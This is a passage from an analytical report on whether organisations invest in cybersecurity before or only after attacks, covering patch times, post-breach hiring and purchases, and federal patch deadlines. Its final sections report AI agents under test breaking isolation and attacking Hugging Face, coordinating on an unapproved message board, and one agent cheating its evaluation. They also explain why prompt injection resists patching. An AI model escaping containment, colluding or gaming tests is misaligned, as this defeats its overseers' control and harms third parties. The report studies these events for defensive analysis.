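Recent measurements cover far more organisations but are a weaker test, because they compare different flaws instead of following one flaw before and after an attack. The credit-rating agency Moody's, in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), examined about 9,500 companies and public bodies whose debt it rates. Its affiliate Bitsight scans the internet for vulnerable systems, and Moody's counted the days from when Bitsight first detected each flaw until the flaw was no longer visible from outside.

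| Kind of flaw | Median time visible | Chance of disappearing on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the KEV catalogue | 107 days | 0.65% |
| In the KEV catalogue | 87 days | 0.79% |
| In the catalogue and linked to ransomware | 59 days | 1.17% |

The last column is calculated from the medians, assuming that a flaw's chance of disappearing stays the same every day. On that assumption, known exploitation makes a flaw about 23% more likely to disappear on any given day. A link to ransomware, in which attackers lock up an organisation's data and demand payment, makes it about 80% more likely.

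Administrators were slow to deal with flaws whether or not attackers were using them, and the first two rows differ by only 20 days. That is hard to explain if organisations either wait for attacks or ration their effort sensibly, because in both cases administrators should leave most flaws alone and deal quickly with the exploited ones. The small gap favours the capacity view, in which administrators put exploited flaws first but can't go much faster.

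The ransomware figure complicates this, because it means organisations can move faster for some flaws. They may save their limited capacity for flaws linked to ransomware, which make up only about 20% of KEV entries. They may also hurry because ransomware stops their own business, while quiet theft of customer records mainly hurts the customers. This is the critics' argument about incentives. Both explanations would produce the same medians, so these figures can't distinguish between them. CISA also sets shorter deadlines for ransomware flaws, and some organisations may just be following its guidance.

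The kinds of equipment affected could make the gap in how quickly exploited and other flaws are fixed look too small. The KEV catalogue has a disproportionate number of flaws in firewalls, gateways and remote access systems, which are often hard to take offline. Comparing flaws in equipment that is equally hard to take offline might show that exploitation speeds up fixes more. But exploited flaws are probably also more serious on average, so administrators might have fixed many of them quickly anyway.

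More money does not seem to make organisations patch much faster. Moody's found no clear relationship between how fast organisations patch and how many systems they have on the internet, and those with larger revenues did at least as well as those with smaller revenues. If staff and budgets were the main limit, rich companies should have a clearer lead, unless their systems are harder to patch.

Regulators may also be able to make organisations act before an attack does. In an average month of 2025, 85% of Japanese companies outside finance had a KEV flaw that had been visible for at least 45 days, compared with 41% of Japanese financial institutions. Moody's thinks this gap is partly due to formal security rules for the financial sector and partly to the older systems that other companies still use.

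Moody's published the 87-day figure in March 2026, in *AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them*, although news coverage in October presented it as new. Poireault (2026) reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that Moody's used data from February for its October report and warned that fixing times might have changed since. The figures therefore predate the year's surge in Microsoft patches.

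### Hiring after a breach

Researchers cannot tell from patching records whether attacks also lead organisations to spend more. To find out, they use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that suffered an event with the change in a similar group that did not. The second group is needed because a company's budget might have grown even without a breach. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the event.

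*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, by Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, applied this method to online job advertisements in the United States from 2010 to 2020, comparing 1,435 organisations that had announced a breach with 87,628 that had not. The comparison matters because the breached organisations were also hiring more in general. They advertised 31% more cybersecurity jobs in the six months after a breach than in the six months before, but their advertisements for all jobs rose by 26%, so most of the apparent reaction could have been ordinary growth.

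Bana's team found that a breach raised an organisation's chance of advertising a cybersecurity job in a given month by 2.1 percentage points, after allowing for what other organisations did. The increase was 1.3 points in the first quarter after the breach was announced and 3.4 in the second. For legal and public relations jobs, it was 1.5 points in the first quarter and 4 in the second. The team later reported that breached firms often recruited public relations staff before security staff, and estimated that the extra hiring across all three kinds of work added an average of $61,961 a year in wages.

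For every 100 breached organisations, about two more advertised for security staff in a typical month than expected. Attacks do lead to hiring, but the great majority of organisations seem not to have changed their plans because of one. Some may have hired an outside security company or trained existing staff, which job advertisements would not show. The study also excludes many small businesses, because it leaves out organisations with fewer than 100 advertisements in the whole period.

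Breached organisations placed about 129 advertisements a month, while organisations that had not been breached placed about 11. The method allows for steady differences like this, but large organisations might also have been expanding their security teams faster for other reasons. Two checks make that less likely. Advertisements for unrelated jobs did not rise after a breach. Hacking and card fraud raised the chance of advertising a security job by 3.6 percentage points, while lost laptops and paper documents had no effect.

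Those checks also support the view that organisations respond sensibly to evidence. These companies hired security specialists only when a loss had exposed a weakness that specialists could fix, whereas a company in a panic might hire them after any embarrassing loss.

Hiring lawyers and public relations staff fits the critics' view better, because those employees protect the company rather than the people whose data it lost. Bana and colleagues also found that when a breach led to a sharp rise in news coverage and online searches, firms' hiring shifted towards security staff. If the publicity caused this shift, the firms were probably responding to pressure as well as to what the breach had taught them about their systems, since publicity doesn't make a firm's systems weaker.

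### Buying security products after ransomware

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) examines what security products were bought by 102 US organisations that had publicly disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. It matches each with an organisation that had no known attack but was in the same detailed industry category and had a similar number of employees. A commercial database listed the security products each organisation used in 2018 and in 2022.

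The team cared more about the breadth of a firm's security than the number of products it used, since a firm with four firewalls may still have no way to recover lost data. One measure was how many of five security functions a firm covered: identifying what it has, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. Another was how many of the database's 12 product categories it used. A third was how many of four core categories it used: firewalls, control of user accounts, protection for individual devices, and software that gathers security records for analysis.

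| Average per firm | Attacked firms, 2018 to 2022 | Other firms, 2018 to 2022 | Estimated effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered, out of 5 | 1.54 to 2.42 | 1.51 to 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Categories covered, out of 12 | 1.87 to 4.31 | 2.01 to 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Core categories, out of 4 | 1.31 to 1.91 | 1.41 to 1.37 | 0.64 |
| All security products | 2.43 to 6.51 | 2.46 to 5.11 | 1.51 |

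The last column gives the study's own estimates, which differ slightly from what the averages imply. The first three effects are statistically significant, but the effect on the total number of products is not. Its margin of error runs from about 0.3 fewer products to 3.3 more, so the data are consistent with no effect but also with a large increase.

Attacks therefore led firms to fill gaps in their protection, and the improvement was still there two or three years later. But on average, the attacked firms still covered fewer than half of the five functions. If they had put off security only because they hadn't yet been attacked, many seem to have kept putting it off afterwards. Some may have strengthened their security in ways the database doesn't record, such as by making better backups with software they already had.

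Before the attacks, the two groups had almost the same protection by these measures, which makes it harder to explain the attacked firms' later purchases as careless firms catching up with responsible ones. The attacked firms also found money for products that similar firms did without, so a fixed lack of money cannot fully explain their earlier gaps in protection. This result fits both the critics' view and the view that firms learn from evidence. Choosing between them would require knowing whether the products would have been worth buying in 2018, which depends partly on whether protection works better when bought early.

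Hajizada and colleagues also report that attacked firms turned more towards the largest security vendors and those selling several kinds of product. This finding is less certain, because the attacked firms started with fewer products from vendors with a broad range and by 2022 used about as many as the others, an average of 7.31 compared with 7.25. These averages are also higher than the firms' average number of security products of all kinds, so the study must have counted products differently for the two comparisons.

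### Why firms improved without an attack

The firms with no known attack also improved between 2018 and 2022, adding an average of about 0.4 security functions and 1.6 product categories. This was roughly half to two-thirds of what the attacked firms added, which suggests that much of the attacked firms' improvement would have happened anyway. However, the firms with no known attack made no progress in the four core categories.

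Part of the general rise may come from changes in the database, which classified products differently in the two years and may have covered more of them in 2022. Such changes could make both groups appear to have bought more than they did, but they matter little when comparing the groups if they affected both equally.

The rest of the rise need not be proactive either. A firm that buys a firewall because a competitor has been paying ransoms is still reacting to an attack. Hajizada and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which security managers followed other firms when choosing products. But Hajizada and colleagues' own method measures only the extra effect of a firm being attacked itself. If ransomware frightened whole industries into spending more, the increase would appear in both attacked firms and comparison firms and cancel out, so their estimate would understate how much attacks drive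 spending. Some comparison firms may also have suffered attacks they never disclosed, which would also make the estimate too low.

Other studies that Hajizada's team reviews suggest that firms invested more after a breach when it had been costly and when outsiders had detected it. A costly breach gives a firm better reason to spend, as the economic models predict. Detection by outsiders could prompt spending by embarrassing managers and by showing that the firm's own monitoring had failed. Another of these studies found that breached firms spent more on information technology but started fewer new projects.

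### Warnings without an attack

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) directly challenges the idea that only attacks lead to spending. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and 64% said they planned to spend more on security as a result. In May 2026 it asked the same organisations about the hacking abilities of the most advanced AI models, such as Mythos, and 85% said that learning of these abilities had led them to plan more spending. IBM concludes that organisations are starting to act on future risks instead of waiting for an incident.

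The two percentages probably describe different groups. Only 456 of the 602 organisations replied in May, and 356 of those had heard about the new models. The 85% presumably refers to these 356, since an organisation can't respond to news it hasn't heard. That makes about 303 organisations, or 66% of those that replied, close to the 64% who planned to spend more after their own breach.

Every organisation in the survey had also suffered a breach within about the previous 14 months. The results therefore can't show how an organisation that had never been attacked would respond to a warning. IBM counts one in four of the malicious breaches as AI-enabled, so some of those surveyed had already experienced an attack using AI. The responses are only plans, and a finance director may later refuse the bigger budget that a manager promised after hearing alarming news. IBM, which sells security products,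 sponsored and analysed the survey.

The 64% may be more informative than the 85%, because it means about a third of organisations did not plan to spend more even after a breach. The UK figure was 61%, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). A year earlier, 51% of breached organisations had said they would not increase their spending, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, which covers the previous edition of the survey. IBM suggested that organisations had become more disciplined about judging which security projects work. Some may have decided their existing protection was about right, since even a firm that spends the right amount will sometimes be breached. Others may have moved money within the same budget, or had none to add.

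## Whether protection bought before an attack works better

Buying protection late matters only if buying it earlier would have prevented losses. An organisation that buys early is protected for more time. A hospital that adds a second login check in 2026, instead of after a break-in in 2029, gets three more years of protection but also pays for three more years. Researchers have tried to measure whether buying early is worth the extra cost, and whether organisations also choose better protection when they buy before an attack.

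### Why protected firms can look less safe

Comparing firms that have a protection with firms that don't is misleading, because many firms buy it after a breach. In an invented example, a product halves a firm's chance of a breach, from 20% a year to 10%. At the start of the year, 200 of 1,000 firms have it. During the year, 20 of those 200 suffer a breach, and so do 160 of the other 800. Half of the 160 then buy the product. At the end of the year, 280 firms have the product, and 100 of them (36%) had a breach. Of the 720 without it, 80 (11%) did, so a survey taken then would make the product seem to triple the risk.

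Firms that attract attackers also tend to buy more protection, which distorts the comparison in the same direction. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, cites a study by Angst and colleagues in which US hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach.

### Healthcare organisations

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) distinguishes security spending before a breach from spending after one. It uses five years of records on security investments and breaches at 2,386 US healthcare organisations. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* gives the years as 2005 to 2009.

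They used a Cox proportional hazards model, a statistical method for studying how long it takes for something to happen, in this case a breach. The hazard is the rate at which breaches occur at a given time among organisations that have not yet had one. The model assumes that

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that all the organisations share, and it can change over time in any way. The x's are features of each organisation, such as its size and security spending, and each β measures how strongly a feature raises or lowers the hazard. "Proportional" means that if one hospital's hazard is 80% of another's in the first month, it is 80% in every later month, as long as their features stay the same. The model can also include organisations that never had a breach, by counting them as unbreached until the records end.

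The main analysis counted security products, such as firewalls and encryption. As a check, Kwon and Johnson repeated it using estimates of what the products cost, and got consistent results. Each extra unit of proactive investment lowered the hazard by about 4% (β = −0.041, a hazard ratio of 0.96), while reactive investment had almost no effect. However, the margins of error overlap, ranging from a fall of about 1% to a fall of 7% for proactive investment, and from a fall of 3% to a rise of 4% for reactive investment.

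Johnson adds in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that proactive investment was also more cost-effective, counting the costs of both security and disclosing breaches. But the spending figures used to check this are estimates based on typical market prices and each organisation's size, not what hospitals actually paid.

The results cast doubt on the economic models in which a defender does well by letting attackers reveal the weak points. Johnson's explanation, in Bitsight's *Security Risk Management*, is that organisations that invest before an attack have to study their own weaknesses, so they learn more than those that only respond to the last failure.

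The difference may also arise because only an organisation that has already had a breach can invest reactively, and a hospital that has had one breach may be more likely than others to have another, whatever it buys. Kwon and Johnson correct for how organisations select themselves into the two groups, and they control for size, equipment and links to universities. But one of their results suggests that some differences between the groups remained. In a model that classes investment only as proactive or not, the hazard is 94% lower for proactive investors, which seems too large a reduction to come from the timing of a few standard products alone.

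### Israeli firms and the 2017 directive

Gandal's team used a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021. It asked which of 20 precautions each firm took and whether the firm had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months. The analysis covers 993 firms that knew of a security directive Israel's National Cyber Directorate issued in June 2017. Of these, 46% had handled an attack.

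The researchers singled out six basic precautions: strong passwords, prompt updates, a second login check, protection against malicious software, encryption, and using only software that its maker still supports. After allowing for size, industry and use of the internet, firms with all six were 9.5 percentage points more likely to have had to deal with an attack, but this comparison is misleading in the same way as the earlier one.

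The survey did not ask when firms had adopted their precautions, so Gandal's team used a method called instrumental variables, which relies on something that affects the precautions but has no other connection with attacks. The team used whether a firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 directive, because firms that said so had probably adopted their precautions before the period the survey asked about.

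By the study's estimates, firms that had implemented the directive were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six precautions and about 5.8 points less likely to have handled an attack. If the precautions explain the whole difference in attacks, having all six lowers the chance of an attack by 5.8 ÷ 0.154, or about 38 points. For the firms most at risk, which are large, have high revenues, sell online and use cloud services, the chance would fall from 80% to 42%.

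This estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5, and the p-value is 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The survey also counted attempted attacks that a security team had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the firms that handled an attack reported any harm.

The raw figures show why the result depends so heavily on the method.

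| Share of firms that handled an attack | Implemented the directive | Did not, or only partly |
|---|---|---|
| All six basic precautions | 47% | 65% |
| Not all six | 38% | 41% |

Gandal and colleagues think the gap between 47% and 65% reflects timing, because firms in the second group were more likely to have adopted the precautions after an attack. That is plausible, but it does not mean that late purchases protect less. A firm that buys all six precautions the day after an attack still counts as attacked, even if they protect it perfectly from then on. The study is evidence that precautions work, but only indirect evidence that early ones work better than late ones.

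### Better-managed firms

A well-run firm may buy protection early and also suffer fewer breaches for other reasons, such as more careful staff or fewer forgotten servers. Early buyers would then have fewer breaches than late buyers even if the protection had no effect.

The Israeli study has the same problem. Gandal's team treats implementing the directive as a sign of vigilance, and assumes that vigilance reduces attacks only by leading a firm to take more precautions. But vigilant managers probably do many other useful things that a list of 20 precautions leaves out, and the method counts all of that benefit as an effect of the precautions. Some firms may also have implemented the directive because of an attack, which the researchers argue would make the true effect larger than their estimate.

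Gandal and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, which followed 311 US-listed companies for eight years to examine how breaches and investment affected each other. Li's team estimated how aware each company was of security by counting security terms in its official filings. Companies that were more aware of threats responded to breaches by spending more on their computer systems in general than on security products. Those that knew more about countermeasures used these systems better and got broader protection than security spending alone provided.

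This suggests that a company whose old systems keep causing breaches may need to replace them rather than buy security products earlier. But the wording of a filing may depend as much on a company's lawyers as on its engineers, and companies that write knowledgeably about security may also be better managed. Gandal's team says its own study differs from Li's in explicitly addressing the timing of investment.

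An experiment could settle the matter. A government might offer a thousand small businesses a free second login check, giving it to a randomly chosen half now and to the rest a year later. The two groups would then be equally well managed, on average. Gandal and colleagues call for field experiments of this general kind.

### Deadlines for federal agencies

Rules can make well-run and badly run organisations act at the same time. In November 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01* gave US federal civilian agencies deadlines for fixing every flaw in the KEV catalogue. The default was two weeks, or six months for flaws with CVE numbers from before 2021. An agency that could not apply a fix in time had to take the machine off its network, and CISA allowed no exceptions. But agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches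 Based on Risk*.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used Bitsight's internet scans to compare these agencies with organisations that the deadlines did not bind. On average, federal agencies fixed 63% more of the flaws on time, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Of the critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. The scans covered only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue and were almost entirely of internet-facing systems.

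Size may explain part of this gap, because many federal agencies are large and Edwards also found that organisations with more employees fixed KEV flaws faster. Being in government does not explain the gap, because the government sector as a whole, including state and local bodies, was among the slowest.

Using CISA's own figures, Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley report in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that the share of KEV flaws exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies. It fell by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but were not bound by the deadlines. If both groups had started with 100 such flaws in every 1,000, the agencies would have ended with 28 and the others with 69.

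This comparison is better than a single snapshot, though CISA was assessing its own rule and the two groups may have started from very different levels. The 31% fall outside the agencies is also a reason not to credit the directive with all of the agencies' improvement. But the directive may have caused some of that fall too, because the catalogue is public and anyone can copy its deadlines. If so, comparing agencies with everyone else would understate the directive's effect.

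### What a deadline cannot fix

The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Information Systems at Increased Risk* (2025) reports that in July 2023 the department, which had about 201,000 machines and other devices, had 9,384 KEV findings at least 30 days past their deadlines. Of these, 4,634 were more than a year late, up from 411 a year earlier. That rise looks worse than it was, because the catalogue was only about eight months old in July 2022 and few of its flaws could yet have been a year overdue.

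Inspectors asked three parts of the department why flaws had gone unfixed for over a year. The Bureau of Land Management, which had about a fifth of the equipment and half of the year-old findings, blamed "priorities and lack of resources". The Bureau of Reclamation believed many of its affected machines were out of service, but they were still on the network. Staff in the Office of the Secretary were confused about who was responsible for which machines. Two of the three had also formally accepted the risk of some flaws, or were about to, although the directive did not allow this.

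Most of these answers support the view that organisations lack capacity. An agency can be given a deadline and still not know which machines it owns. But inspectors asked the department in 2018 for a proper inventory of its internet-facing systems, and in 2021 it reported that it had kept one when it had not. More staff would not necessarily have prevented that.

### Whether pressure weakens protection

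Kwon and Johnson found that proactive investment helped less when organisations were under regulatory pressure. In their cost-based check, a unit of investment lowered the hazard by about 4% without a legal requirement and by about 1% with one, a difference only just large enough to distinguish from chance. They suggest that a hospital under a mandate may buy whatever satisfies the rule instead of studying its own risks.

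This result need not conflict with the federal ones, because Kwon and Johnson measured breaches avoided per unit of investment, while Edwards and CISA measured flaws fixed. A rule could make each dollar less effective and still improve security by making organisations spend much more. Kwon and Johnson's estimates are consistent with this. At zero investment, organisations under a legal requirement had a hazard 79% lower than those without one. Organisations that have to follow such laws may differ in other ways, so this is a poor guide to what a law would do elsewhere, but it doesn't support the idea that regulation makes hospitals less safe. Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* reports that the same researchers also found that mandates improve protection among the worst hospitals.

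How specific a rule is probably matters too. A hospital with a general duty to protect patient records has to work out what to buy, and a careless one may buy the wrong thing. KEV deadlines apply to specific flaws with stated remedies, so complying can help even an agency that has learned nothing about its own risks. Counts of fixed flaws do not show whether federal agencies suffered fewer breaches as a result.

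KEV deadlines are also weak evidence about proactive security, because a flaw enters the catalogue only after attackers have tried to use it. The deadlines make organisations react faster to attacks on others. According to CISA, attackers start using 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days, so even an agency that always meets a two-week deadline will often be exposed to attacks before it patches.

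An older directive, BOD 19-02, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix the next most serious, whether or not anyone had exploited them. ExecutiveGov reports that the June 2026 directive, BOD 26-04, revokes both earlier directives. Of the four factors BOD 26-04 uses to set deadlines, only KEV status depends on whether an attack has happened.

CISA's Chris Butera said that flaws meeting at least three of the four criteria need a fix within three days, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Taken literally, that would include some flaws that nobody has yet exploited. CISA found that only about 1% of agencies' flaws would need a fix that fast and that more than 60% could wait for the next system update. Butera expects agencies to meet the deadline despite deep cuts to their budgets and staff.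 The Interior Department's record under a two-week deadline is a reason to doubt that, although a much shorter list of urgent flaws should help.

The new rule will also reach some private companies, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making providers adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. It is too early to measure the effect on agencies or providers, but CISA was already setting very short deadlines in October. On the 27th, agencies had two days left to patch flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

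## Whether AI agents repeat the pattern and make waiting costlier

Most flaws in an organisation's software come from whoever wrote it, but an organisation that runs an AI agent creates much of the exposure itself by choosing which records the agent can read and which actions it can take. It can make those choices carefully on the first day, without waiting for an attack or a patch.

### What breached organisations had in place

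IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that about one in five of the 602 breached organisations surveyed by the Ponemon Institute had suffered an attack on an AI model or application. Of those, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, which limit who can use a model and what it can reach. IBM (2025) reported such attacks at 13% of organisations, 97% of which lacked the controls. Only about 120 organisations in the 2026 survey had suffered such an attack, so the fall from 97% to 92% could be due to chance.

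The 92% figure does not show that missing controls led to the attacks. If 92% of all firms lacked controls, firms with and without them would be equally likely to have an incident. The figure needs to be compared with the share that lacked controls among firms with no AI-related incident. IBM provides part of this comparison by reporting that only 40% of the organisations it studied used access controls on AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, 1,000 such firms would divide as follows.

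| | AI-related incident | No AI-related incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacked AI access controls | 184 | 416 | 600 |
| Had AI access controls | 16 | 384 | 400 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

On these figures, 31% of the firms without controls had an AI-related incident, compared with 4% of the firms with them. Hindsight could account for much of this gap. A firm that has just suffered an attack on its AI system will probably conclude that its controls were not "proper", while a firm with identical controls and no incident may report that its controls are. Better-managed firms may also have more controls and fewer incidents. Every firm in the survey had suffered a breach of some kind, so the table can't show how common AI access controls are among firms that had no breach.

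Many of the attacks also began outside the AI system. Joos (2026) reports in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* that attackers at about one in five affected companies got in through a compromised interface between programs, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. Controls on the model alone might not have kept them out.

After their breaches, more than half of the organisations planned to invest in security and governance tools for AI, an increase of 88% on the previous year. That fits the complaint that organisations pay for security only after an attack. IBM sees the same habit in their use of AI for defence, since 50% used AI agents to hunt for intruders or respond to attacks but only 18% used them to look for flaws. Some may have bought the agents because of the breach, so these shares may not apply to organisations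 in general.

### Who knows what the agents can do

An organisation can't limit an agent's access without knowing that the agent exists. IBM found that fewer than half of the organisations it studied were actively securing non-human identities, the accounts and credentials that programs use to log in to other systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, in the same study, 43% of security incidents involved shadow AI, or AI tools that staff use without approval. That share had more than doubled in a year, but more than two-thirds of organisations still had no process for limiting such tools.

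Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reports more alarming figures from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security standard for AI agents. The briefing found that 80% of organisations had seen risky behaviour by agents, such as unauthorised access to systems, and that only 21% of executives had complete visibility of what agents could access and do. The article gives no sample size or method for either figure. Complete visibility is also a demanding standard, since few executives could honestly claim it for their human employees' access.

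The UK government's survey is sounder evidence because it also covered firms that had never suffered a breach. It found that only about a quarter of the businesses using or considering AI managed its security risks. Some of the rest may have had little to manage, since a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements needs few precautions.

Lack of capacity explains poorly secured agents less well than it explains unpatched systems. A company may have inherited an old payments server that it can't restart, but it chooses to connect an agent to its customer records. It could connect the agent to fewer records, or wait until someone has time to work out what the agent needs. Lack of capacity is a better explanation when employees adopt tools on their own and the security team learns of them later.

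### Getting used to unsafe agents

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, December 2025), Johann Rehberger uses Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to explain why companies give agents more access than they can safely use. Rehberger argues that language models are unreliable, so designers should treat their output as untrusted and check it before another system acts on it. Many companies instead let agents take consequential actions without such checks. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies relax further and drop human review on the grounds that "it worked last time".

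Rehberger adds that competition speeds up this drift. Makers warn users to double-check what a chatbot tells them, yet sell agents that act on the same kind of output, sometimes with unsafe settings switched on by default. This can lead to accidents, and agents have already wiped hard drives and a company's live database. Attackers can also exploit the same misplaced trust.

In Unmitigated Risk's *Talent Isn't a Security Strategy*, a former engineer on Microsoft's Internet Explorer sees an older version of this pattern in ActiveX, which Microsoft shipped in the 1990s while racing Netscape for the browser market. ActiveX let websites use components designed for use only inside Windows. The engineer thought of it when researchers showed that a calendar invitation could lead Google's Gemini assistant to open the shutters in someone's home. In both cases, the maker had connected powerful software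 to content that strangers could write.

Rehberger's essay gives examples but no measurements, so it doesn't show how many companies have relaxed their rules or whether they were wrong to. An agent may save enough work to justify occasional accidents. The essay's argument is stronger on what a clean record can prove. If an agent handles 1,000 ordinary emails without a mistake, its error rate on ordinary emails is probably below 0.3%. But if none of those emails came from an attacker, the record can't be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

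Willison (2025), in a post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before a headline-grabbing attack caused economic harm. IBM's 2026 survey has since put the average loss from prompt injection incidents at $5.89 million. That average must come from few firms, because only about 120 in the survey had an AI-related incident of any kind. If organisations do wait for harm before acting, these losses should lead to more security spending in the next survey.

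### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The company's own report, summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, traces the attack to June. A member of the team that develops Binance's wallets, the systems that store and trade its cryptocurrency, had downloaded a tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who else was on the team.

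In September the attackers compromised another engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they began withdrawing money.

Binance says it stopped 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026. Since a breach in 2019, it had kept departments separate and followed a "zero trust" approach, in which a system does not trust users merely because they are inside the company. However, EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that co-chief executive Yi He said the company loosened some permissions during its drive to adopt AI this year.

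After the theft, Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had suspended deposits and withdrawals and revoked the affected authorisation. It then rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, as Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*. By late November it was restricting staff to the information their jobs required, training them with mock attacks, and bringing in three outside companies to audit its security. It has also promised to spend more on AI-based detection and to set up a fund for security research.

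This looks like the pattern critics describe. Binance tightened access after a breach, relaxed some of it when AI tools made wider access useful, and tightened it again after another breach. It had money and skilled staff, and limiting employees' access to what they need is neither new nor especially expensive. But it isn't clear from Yi He's remark whether the attackers used the permissions Binance had loosened. If they didn't, loosening them may have been a reasonable risk unrelated to the theft.

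People also disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the tool was the only new element. The other steps relied on familiar weaknesses, including an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. On this account, the tool gave the attackers one more way to reach colleagues' computers, but tighter permissions might have stopped them whether or not they used it. The FBI blames a North Korean group for the attack, and North Korea denies it.

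### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, so it had switched off their safety filters. That left isolation as the main protection, and it failed. Akamai, which sells security services, says the intrusion lasted two and a half days and involved about 17,600 recorded actions, with nobody directing it. The attack also passed through a third party's computer.

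Afterwards, OpenAI and Hugging Face published detailed accounts, and the independent evaluator METR investigated. Akamai describes one agent that found cheating was the fastest way to succeed at its test. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

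OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

Tests of attacking ability are unusual because the tester can foresee the need for strong isolation without an incident. The better the models perform, the more the tester depends on that isolation. Still, a tester might reasonably have believed that the isolation was strong enough, and hundreds of agents working together may have been hard to predict. Few ordinary companies run anything similar, but their decisions about their own agents can also affect others, as Hugging Face and the owner of the other computer bore the consequences of OpenAI's decision about its agents.

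### A flaw without a complete patch

Organisations that wait can eventually get a patch that removes most software flaws, but no such patch exists for prompt injection. Help Net Security explains that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. An ordinary program can keep its commands separate from a customer's message, but a language model receives both as text, and an attacker can word a message to influence which parts the model follows.

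Makers can still train models to resist more attacks, or add filters that catch suspicious text. These measures make each attempt less likely to succeed, but they don't stop every attempt, and attackers can keep trying. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the defence stops 99.9%, the chance falls to about 10%, but it rises to 63% after 1,000 messages. Attempts by email cost almost nothing, although real attempts are not independent and a good monitor would notice many of them.

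Delay therefore has different consequences for agents. An administrator who leaves a server unpatched can patch it in an afternoon once attacks begin. A company that has built its work around an agent with broad access can install a better model, but some attacks will still succeed, and the damage will depend on what the agent can access. Tricking an agent that can see only one customer's order exposes that order, but the same trick may expose every order if the agent can search them all.

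### Attacks on firms that were not worth attacking

Many firms have stayed safe with weak security because attacking them would be unprofitable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls these firms "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. Their managers may have judged correctly that nobody would bother to attack them. On this account, a shortage of skilled attackers and the risk of arrest have limited attacks, since weak targets have always been plentiful.

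Murphy and Stone argue that AI loosens each of these limits. Attackers can hand much of the work to a model, people with little training can attempt attacks that once needed an expert, and investigators lose many of the clues, such as attackers' habits and reused tools, that help them identify culprits. Lower costs also change who is worth attacking. For example, a hypothetical attack on a small firm with a 10% chance of yielding $20,000 is worth $2,000 on average. An attacker would not attempt it if it took $5,000 of skilled time, but would if it cost $500.

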